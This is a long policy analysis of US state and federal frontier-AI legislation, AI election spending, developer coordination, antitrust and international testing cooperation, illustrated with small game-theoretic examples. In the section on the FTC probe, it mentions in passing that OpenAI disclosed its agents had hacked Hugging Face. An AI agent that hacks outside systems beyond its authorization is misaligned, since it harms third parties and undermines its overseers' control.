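California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, in September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Legislators had narrowed SB 53 before passing it. A California State Assembly committee document lists changes such as limiting some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the act's text with California's. The two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed with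 SB 315, which the law firm Latham & Watkins describes as substantially modelled on the other two.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | Large frontier developers, on the same pattern |
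| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, plus registration | The same, plus a disclosure statement and fees |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required after the amendments | Every year |
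| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Attorney general |

Each later state kept the core of California's law and added to it. New York shortened the reporting deadline and gave its new office the power to write detailed rules. Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an annual audit among the original duties in New York's RAISE Act, so legislators apparently dropped it when they adopted California's text.

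Illinois also made concessions. Legislators clarified who could act as an auditor and how to protect companies' secrets, partly in response to Anthropic, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. They ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard. A developer can write one framework for all three, report every critical incident within 72 hours and hire an auditor for Illinois. As in the earlier example, complying with the second and third laws costs it much less than complying with the first. Developers therefore have little reason to fear these three laws, but each new state may add a duty, as Illinois did with its audits.

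California also prepared for a federal law. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets the state's Office of Emergency Services approve a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that follows the approved standard also meets its reporting duty in California.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

House Republicans tried to stop state AI laws before any of these three existed. In May 2025 they passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium, with no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later negotiated the main federal bill, called the moratorium a "messaging amendment" and said he was "flabbergasted" when the House passed it.

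In December House Republicans failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, as Semafor's *Debatable* reports. President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of any money from BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, that they don't need for building networks.

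Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But an order can make it expensive for a state to keep one. A state might value its law at 4, expect to spend 1 defending it in court, and see a 30% chance of losing funds worth 12. Keeping the law would then have an expected cost of 4.6, so the state would be better off giving it up, even if it were certain to win in court.

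### Utah, Colorado and Connecticut under pressure

The White House stopped a Utah bill with a letter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the state's House of Representatives, had proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a House committee approved his bill without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill died in the Senate, where the Republican leadership had reasons beyond AI to avoid a quarrel with a Republican president. Voters don't seem to have held the bill against Fiefia, who defeated a sitting state senator in June with almost 70% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

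Colorado is the clearest case of a state giving way, although its law did not concern frontier safety. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI to help decide, for example, who got a job or a loan. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

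The lawsuits probably were not the only cause. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed it once. Outside threats are more likely to succeed when the people who would have to resist them already have doubts.

Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, that same spring. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed it at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May. Lamont signed the bill anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He had threatened to veto an earlier bill in 2024, so he was not a dependable supporter of AI regulation. But Connecticut faced a trade group's letter rather than a lawsuit, so its example doesn't show that a state could have withstood what Colorado faced.

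Hochul and Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, also signed their laws after the executive order, so the threat to broadband money did not deter them. In July the Federal Trade Commission tried another approach by asking for comments on a theory that existing federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. By the end of November neither this theory nor the Justice Department's task force had led to a court ruling.

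### Congress considers a trade

Obernolte needed Democrats, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate. On 4 June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft that offered concessions to the states' defenders. As Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes it, for three years states could not regulate how companies develop AI models, but could still regulate how people use them. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and let independent auditors check them every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day each. CAISI would receive $300 million over three years, about ten times its current budget.

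The draft federal bill borrowed from the state laws it would displace. It used California's revenue threshold of $500 million and its definition of a catastrophic risk, which begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Both sponsors made concessions. Obernolte accepted binding duties for developers, two days after the president signed an order relying on voluntary testing. Trahan accepted the freeze on state laws, which lost her support in her own party. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, criticised the freeze, while two technology trade associations supported the draft. On 16 June, 203 legislators from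 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze, warning that companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption over the next seven weeks. On 23 July they introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas only: risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on consumer protection and children's safety, among others. The narrower bill won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office. *What They're Saying*, also from Trahan's office, reports that another supporter, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, still wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready.

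The three areas were the ones that California, New York and Illinois had regulated. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to "federalize" all three laws. The states would therefore have lost the laws that had helped persuade Congress to act, while residents of the other 47 would have gained protections that their own legislatures had not passed. Saxena also quotes Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, as saying that large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure and outside audits. If he was right, developers no longer considered these duties a major concession in return for a single standard.

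### Spending on the 2026 elections

Meanwhile, AI companies and investors were spending heavily on the 3 November congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate the spending with candidates. The network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

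AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). CNBC's count from federal filings up to 20 October, relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, shows how most of that spending was split between the two sides.

| | Primaries | General election |
|---|---|---|
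| Leading the Future's network | About $26 million | About $8 million |
| Groups favouring stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

More than a quarter of the total went into one race. Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost by 39% to 35%, but his opponent had also campaigned on AI safety, so legislators elsewhere had little reason to conclude that voters punish support for AI regulation. Losing to an opponent of regulation might have frightened legislators in other states, much as Meta's news block in Canada may have warned other governments.

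Both networks were more cautious in the autumn. Sledge (2026) analysed federal filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

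These figures don't include races for state office, where voters will decide much of the future of state AI laws. For example, WYSU (2026) reports that Leading the Future also financed a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Each network also has an affiliated nonprofit that need not name its donors, according to the tracker Citation Needed.

### The turn to a federal floor

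Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and took six more governorships, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The election results changed what each side could expect without a deal. Trahan's party would soon control the House, and developers could expect more state laws if Congress did nothing.

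On 19 November Trahan took back most of what she had conceded. She published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not yet released the full text.

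A federal law that sets only a floor, which states can exceed, is worth much less to developers than a single national standard. Suppose a developer pays 4 a year to comply with existing state laws and expects new ones to add 5. A national standard that replaced them all and cost 6 would save it 3. If the law is only a floor and stricter states still add 4, the developer pays 10, more than the 9 it would pay with no national law. A floor would still save it 1 if a good federal law satisfied most legislatures and the stricter states added only 2. Developers' support for a floor may therefore depend on whether they think states would stop legislating.

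Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would clearly be less protective and would be preempted. It is harder to classify a state law that requires more frequent audits than the federal law but exempts more companies. Until courts settled such questions, developers might have to follow both laws.

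By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any version. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Trahan will have to introduce hers again in January. Democrats will be four votes short of 60 in the Senate, and the president can veto what they pass. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year when they spoke on a panel on 1 December. Delay suits the states with frontier laws, since New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January whatever Congress does.

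### What fifty rulebooks would cost

Industry's best-known figure for the benefits of preemption comes from Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist. In November 2025 he estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 93.5%, is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster.

The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth, not a measure of what companies spend on compliance. It depends on CCIA's assumptions about how quickly companies would adopt AI and how much AI would raise their productivity. If preemption added only half as much tax revenue as Wagener assumes, the total would fall to about $320 billion. To judge whether preemption was worthwhile, Congress would also have to subtract the value of any harm the state laws prevent.

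The figure is even less useful for judging frontier safety laws. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but California was the only state with a frontier safety law when he published his estimate. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses. His concern is reasonable for AI laws in general, but the main duties in the frontier laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

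Schruers's stronger argument is that some rules contradict each other. He told the panel that some online-safety laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed for the check. A company can't solve this by following the strictest rule everywhere, so it has to build separate versions or leave a state. But the three frontier laws differ mainly in strictness, so a developer can satisfy all of them at once.

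Fiefia replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and that they could test different approaches for federal legislators to build on. The June draft supports this point, since it uses California's definitions. He also called three years "a lifetime in AI". A freeze of that length could prevent states from responding to dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress passed it. Butler agreed that a federal law could bring consistency, but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

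The cost argument would be stronger if many states copied Illinois's audit requirement but each wrote its own standard. If ten states each required a separate annual audit costing $3 million, a developer would pay $30 million a year, and the last nine audits would add little safety. States could avoid most of this expense without a federal law by accepting the same audit.

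## Rivalry and coordination among the developers

Frontier developers are divided too. OpenAI's president and Anthropic financed opposing sides in the 2026 elections. The two companies also compete for regulators' goodwill, as when OpenAI offered the Commission a cyber model before Anthropic did. But they have begun talking to each other about safety and the pace of development, and regulators could lose leverage if those talks led to a common position.

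### When a regulator can turn to a rival

Suppose two developers share a market worth 10, so each earns 5 there. The regulator demands tests that would cost each of them 3, and threatens to exclude any developer that refuses. The country values either model alone at 8 and both together at only 9, because they do much the same work. Each untested model does harm worth 2.

If only one developer refuses testing, the regulator will exclude it, because the country gets 8 from the tested model alone but only 7 with the untested one as well. The developer that accepted testing then has the whole market. If both refuse, the regulator will admit both, because the country gets 5 from two untested models and nothing if it excludes them.

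| | Second developer accepts | Second developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First developer accepts | 2 each | First gains 7, second 0 |
| First developer refuses | First gains 0, second 7 | 5 each |

Each developer does better by accepting the regulator's tests, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both refused. The regulator gets its tests only because the developers don't trust each other to refuse.

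That may change if they face the same demand every year. Suppose a developer that gives in first gains 7 this year but only 2 in each later year, because its rival then gives in too. Refusing together brings each developer 5 every year, and is the better choice for a developer that values a gain next year at more than 40% of the same gain this year. If five developers shared the market and the tests cost each of them 1.2, the threshold would rise to 85%, because the first to give in would win the whole market, five times its usual share. A small group can therefore keep refusing together more easily, even without a written agreement. There is no public evidence that frontier developers have done this.

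Shared ownership also weakens rivalry. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, points out that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have stakes in Anthropic. In the example, a developer that owned 27% of its rival would gain only 0.65 from breaking ranks, rather than 2, because it would bear part of the rival's loss. Scarce chips have a similar effect. If the developer that accepted could serve only 7 of the market's 10, it would earn 4, less than the 5 it earns when both refuse.

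The regulator's threat to exclude a developer is also credible only if the two models are close substitutes. If one model alone were worth 5 to the country instead of 8, excluding a single refuser would leave the country with 5, compared with 7 if the regulator didn't exclude it, so the regulator would back down. A European agency that needed Mythos's hacking ability would have gained little from a rival's general chatbot.

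### Open-weight models as an alternative

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. A regulator can test such a model without asking permission, and no foreign government can switch off the copies that hospitals and banks in the regulator's country already have. Under the earlier bargaining formula, if a regulator that had no alternative to a closed model gained an open one worth 4 to it, it could obtain conditions worth 2 more from the closed model's developer.

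Attackers can also download the open model. Suppose they would do 8 units of harm a year using a closed model without safeguards, but could do 6 of those units using the open model instead. Safeguards on the closed model would then prevent only 2 units of harm a year. The open model therefore strengthens the regulator's bargaining position while reducing the benefit of the safeguards it is bargaining for.

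Open models undermine some conditions more than others. A test of how often a medical assistant makes mistakes remains just as useful to a hospital, but refusals of dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model and delays to its release all lose value as open models catch up. Developers can also use this argument, as Anthropic did when it defended Fable 5 in June.

A regulator must set any conditions on an open model before its release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the US government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, calls restrictions on open models the first pillar of his plan. It likens this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market.

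A closed developer can monitor its users and block some of their requests, and an open developer cannot, so even a misuse test designed in good faith would probably be harder for open models to pass. Open models could in fact be more dangerous, but closed developers also have a commercial reason to support the test.

### Private power and state control

CERRE compares jurisdictions by how willing and able the state is to control AI, and by how concentrated private power is. A few powerful firms are easier to monitor but harder to control. When power is spread among many firms, officials find it harder to see what is happening, but have more power over each firm once they work out how to intervene. In the numerical example, a regulator can easily put the same question to two developers, but the developers can also easily refuse together.

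Concentration can limit a regulator's choices even without an agreement among the firms. CERRE suggests that a few companies that influence one another may come to pursue the same narrow set of ideas. A regulator that asks each of them for a safety test might then receive versions of the same test, all with the same weakness.

CERRE says the AI Act pushes the EU towards combining strong regulation with concentrated private power, which it expects to cause tension and mistakes. It recommends moderate state control and a more competitive industry. To get there, it suggests using competition law and the Digital Markets Act, and working with the middle powers. More competing suppliers would help a regulator that needs an alternative to Anthropic, but the EU would probably have to wait years for them, and the AI Office would have more companies to supervise.

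The paper describes private firms in China as in effect subordinate to the state, and finds that US federal policy is moving in the same direction. A foreign regulator gains little from having several developers to choose from if one government decides what all of them may offer. Britain found this in September, when it faced losing access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's next models.

### What the developers have agreed so far

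The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' oldest joint body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on testing and supports safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement doesn't commit the companies to any terms with regulators.

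In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for a way to slow frontier AI development (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). The letter doesn't bind their employers, but companies that compete for the same few researchers have reason to take it seriously.

Amodei published his own proposals on 12 September in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed coordination among developers in democratic countries, eventually extending to other countries. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives an example of what such coordination could involve. If a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass agreed safety checks before continuing. Amodei also suggested that developers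 could agree on limits to the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and xAI's Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a variation of the idea, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse it, arguing that each company already has a strong incentive to correct its models because customers won't buy a dangerous product.

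None of these statements was an agreement to slow down. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the three companies had been talking for several weeks, apparently about cooperation on safety rather than a general slowdown.

A coordinated slowdown could help regulators that want delays. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer 3 units if its rivals launch, but only 1 if they wait too. By asking all of them to wait, a regulator could then get the month's delay at a third of the cost to each developer. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that she would invite the main developers to discuss how Europe could support their efforts. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, was more suspicious, saying that the calls came from companies at the top of the class that wanted to stay there. Constantin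 notes that EU law has required testing, risk mitigation and incident reports from the developers of the most capable models since August 2025, and that Amodei's essay does not mention Europe.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text. Each company promises the following.

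- Controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary and that Trump said they were "morally" binding.

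| Arrangement | What is binding | Terms towards regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members' agreement to share information, with no known penalties | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing | None; employees ask for a way to slow down |
| Amodei's call and the replies | Nothing among the companies; Anthropic made its own pledge on evaluators | None yet |
| White House accord | Nothing in law | Controls, audits and board oversight, but no duty to give officials access or delay a release |

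The accord could still affect later negotiations. It says that it may make sense to turn the four promises into law. If Congress did so, standards that the companies wrote together could become the starting point, and a regulator that wanted more would have to explain why the industry's version was inadequate.

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Holland & Knight warns that a promise to develop models more slowly could count as an output restriction, even if the motive was safety. Developers would run less risk if they invested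 jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable.

Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed common safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and competition. Roger Alford, another former official of the division, warns that companies that agree not to introduce safety measures could face charges of jointly holding down quality.

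Two cases show how antitrust law can protect a government's bargaining position. In the 1980s, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients at public expense jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined carmakers €875 million because they had agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Developers that jointly refused a government's contract terms, or agreed to offer regulators only the legal minimum, would take a similar legal risk. A broad antitrust exemption could remove that risk and weaken regulators' ability to turn to a rival developer.

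Developers may also be avoiding useful cooperation because they fear breaking antitrust law. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that commercial pressure could lead to a race to the bottom on safety, and that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could help prevent it. An article in Lawfare, an American law and security publication, suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reassure developers by issuing guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on a replacement only in February 2026.

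Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He wants a process that includes more groups. Cohere competes with the largest companies, so Gomez has his own interest here, but the danger he describes is real. If the leading developers agree on a testing standard that costs any company 20 a year, one that earns 500 can easily afford it, but a newcomer expecting to earn 15 will stay out, and the regulator will have one fewer alternative to the leading developers.

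American officials share some of this suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Sharing model vulnerabilities would be similar, but agreeing on release dates or the pace of training would not. Guidance binds only the agencies, so states and private companies could still sue.

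OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Amodei was asking for help with limits on the pace of development as well as with talks, so the two don't necessarily disagree. Developers can probably share a jailbreak warning without a waiver, but they can hardly agree to cap the computing power they use for training.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption that covers much less than Amodei's plan. Asianet Newsable reports that it would protect sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still debating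 what to add to that bill at the end of November. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies were also asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

The senators' version avoids much of Gomez's objection, because companies can share information about threats without deciding when anyone may release a model. An exemption for joint limits on development would need stronger safeguards, such as including officials and smaller developers in the meetings and publishing the minutes.

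### What the FTC is investigating

The day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. ABC News reports that the investigation covers possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. It isn't known to concern antitrust, despite the debate over waivers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) distinguishes the investigation from the agency's 2024 study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies.

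The FTC opened the investigation in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The agency is expected to demand information, seek testimony from executives and examine the research group METR, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. By early October it had not said whether it had found any violations. Because the FTC can compel companies to answer its questions, it could compare several developers' accounts, as the Commission could.

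### Why developers may want binding rules

Developers sometimes ask for regulation. In June Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of models for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A model from Cornell and Carnegie Mellon universities offers another explanation for why developers ask for regulation.

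Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for hospitals. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. The developer builds some safety into the model, and the specialist can add more before selling it. Either company can pull out, and if one does, neither earns anything.

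In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they split the revenue equally. If the developer adds s and the final level is S, their profits are

developer: S/2 − s²

specialist: S/2 − (S − s)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost it as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5.

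If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, just below the level the two would have reached anyway, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist will make up the difference to stay in business. The product becomes slightly less safe, the developer earns more and the specialist is left with almost nothing.

| Minimum level of safety | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
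|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak rule on the specialist alone will lower safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. A rule at or above the unregulated level cannot have this effect. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer takes a larger share. In countries that can regulate only their own hospitals and banks, a powerful developer may therefore respond to a weak rule by leaving more of the safety work to its customers.

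The last row shows why both companies might welcome a stricter rule. Each pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the extra revenue, so both add too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. A law makes the promise reliable, and in this example it doubles the final level of safety and raises each company's profit by a third.

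The model has one developer and one regulator, and its simplest version assumes that customers pay more for safer products. But rival developers can face a similar problem. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 4 and increases public trust in AI, and that increase is worth 3 to the developer and 3 to its rival. Neither developer will add the safeguard alone, because doing so would lose it 1. If a law requires both to add it, each gains 2.

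The same law could also keep new competitors out, so a developer's request for regulation doesn't reveal its motive. The terms it supports may be better evidence. California's law has a revenue threshold that spares most newcomers, so a company that mainly wanted to burden them would have little reason to support the law. A company worried about racing its largest rivals could accept it.

Developers can also lobby together for a law, which carries less legal risk than a private agreement because American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. OpenAI said in September that it supported Obernolte and Trahan's proposed federal bill. If developers want a law that also binds their rivals, legislators can ask for stricter terms in return. A single state or small country has less to offer, because developers that slow down under its law still compete with rivals elsewhere that have not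 slowed down.

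## How regulators pool their bargaining power, and what it costs

Regulators acting alone tend to ask for too little testing because each counts only the benefit to its own residents, as it does with safeguards built into a model.

Suppose five countries would benefit from testing before a release. Each week of testing leaves the developer 4 units worse off, and a country that asks for a week has to give up other terms worth 4 units.

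| Week of testing | Value to each country | Value to all five | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| Second | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| Fourth | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Fifth | 1 | 5 | 4 |

A country acting alone asks for two weeks, because the third is worth only 3 to it. The other four benefit from those two weeks without paying and have no reason to pay for more. If the five acted together, they would ask for all five weeks and pay 0.8 each per week, and their combined gain would rise from 47 to 65. Paul Samuelson's *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954) gives the general rule that a group should keep adding to a shared good as long as each addition is worth more to all its members combined than it costs.

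But each country would do better still by leaving the group. A member gets 17 from five weeks of testing and pays 4, so it gains 13. If it left, the other four would still find four weeks worth paying for, and it would get 16 without paying anything. Scott Barrett found a similar problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), where many countries stay in an agreement only if cooperating brings them little more than acting alone. Regulators that pool their powers therefore need a way to keep members from leaving, or must ask so little of them that they don't mind staying.

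### Sharing information and tests

Sharing information requires the least of regulators. On 9 November 2026 nine countries, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, signed the Paris Declaration with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), they agree to publish their non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. They promise less on serious incidents, where they only recognise the value of sharing information quickly and of exploring whether a mechanism for doing so would help.

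The declaration contains no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power. A government that withholds its findings can expect others to withhold theirs, but only if they notice. Secrecy agreements with developers also limit what a willing government can share.

The limit to non-sensitive findings matters most for restricted models. Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. This is sensible for public reports, but a regulator without its own access to a model that can hack needs those details, so the institutes would also need a confidential way to exchange them.

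Joint tests require more work from each participant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

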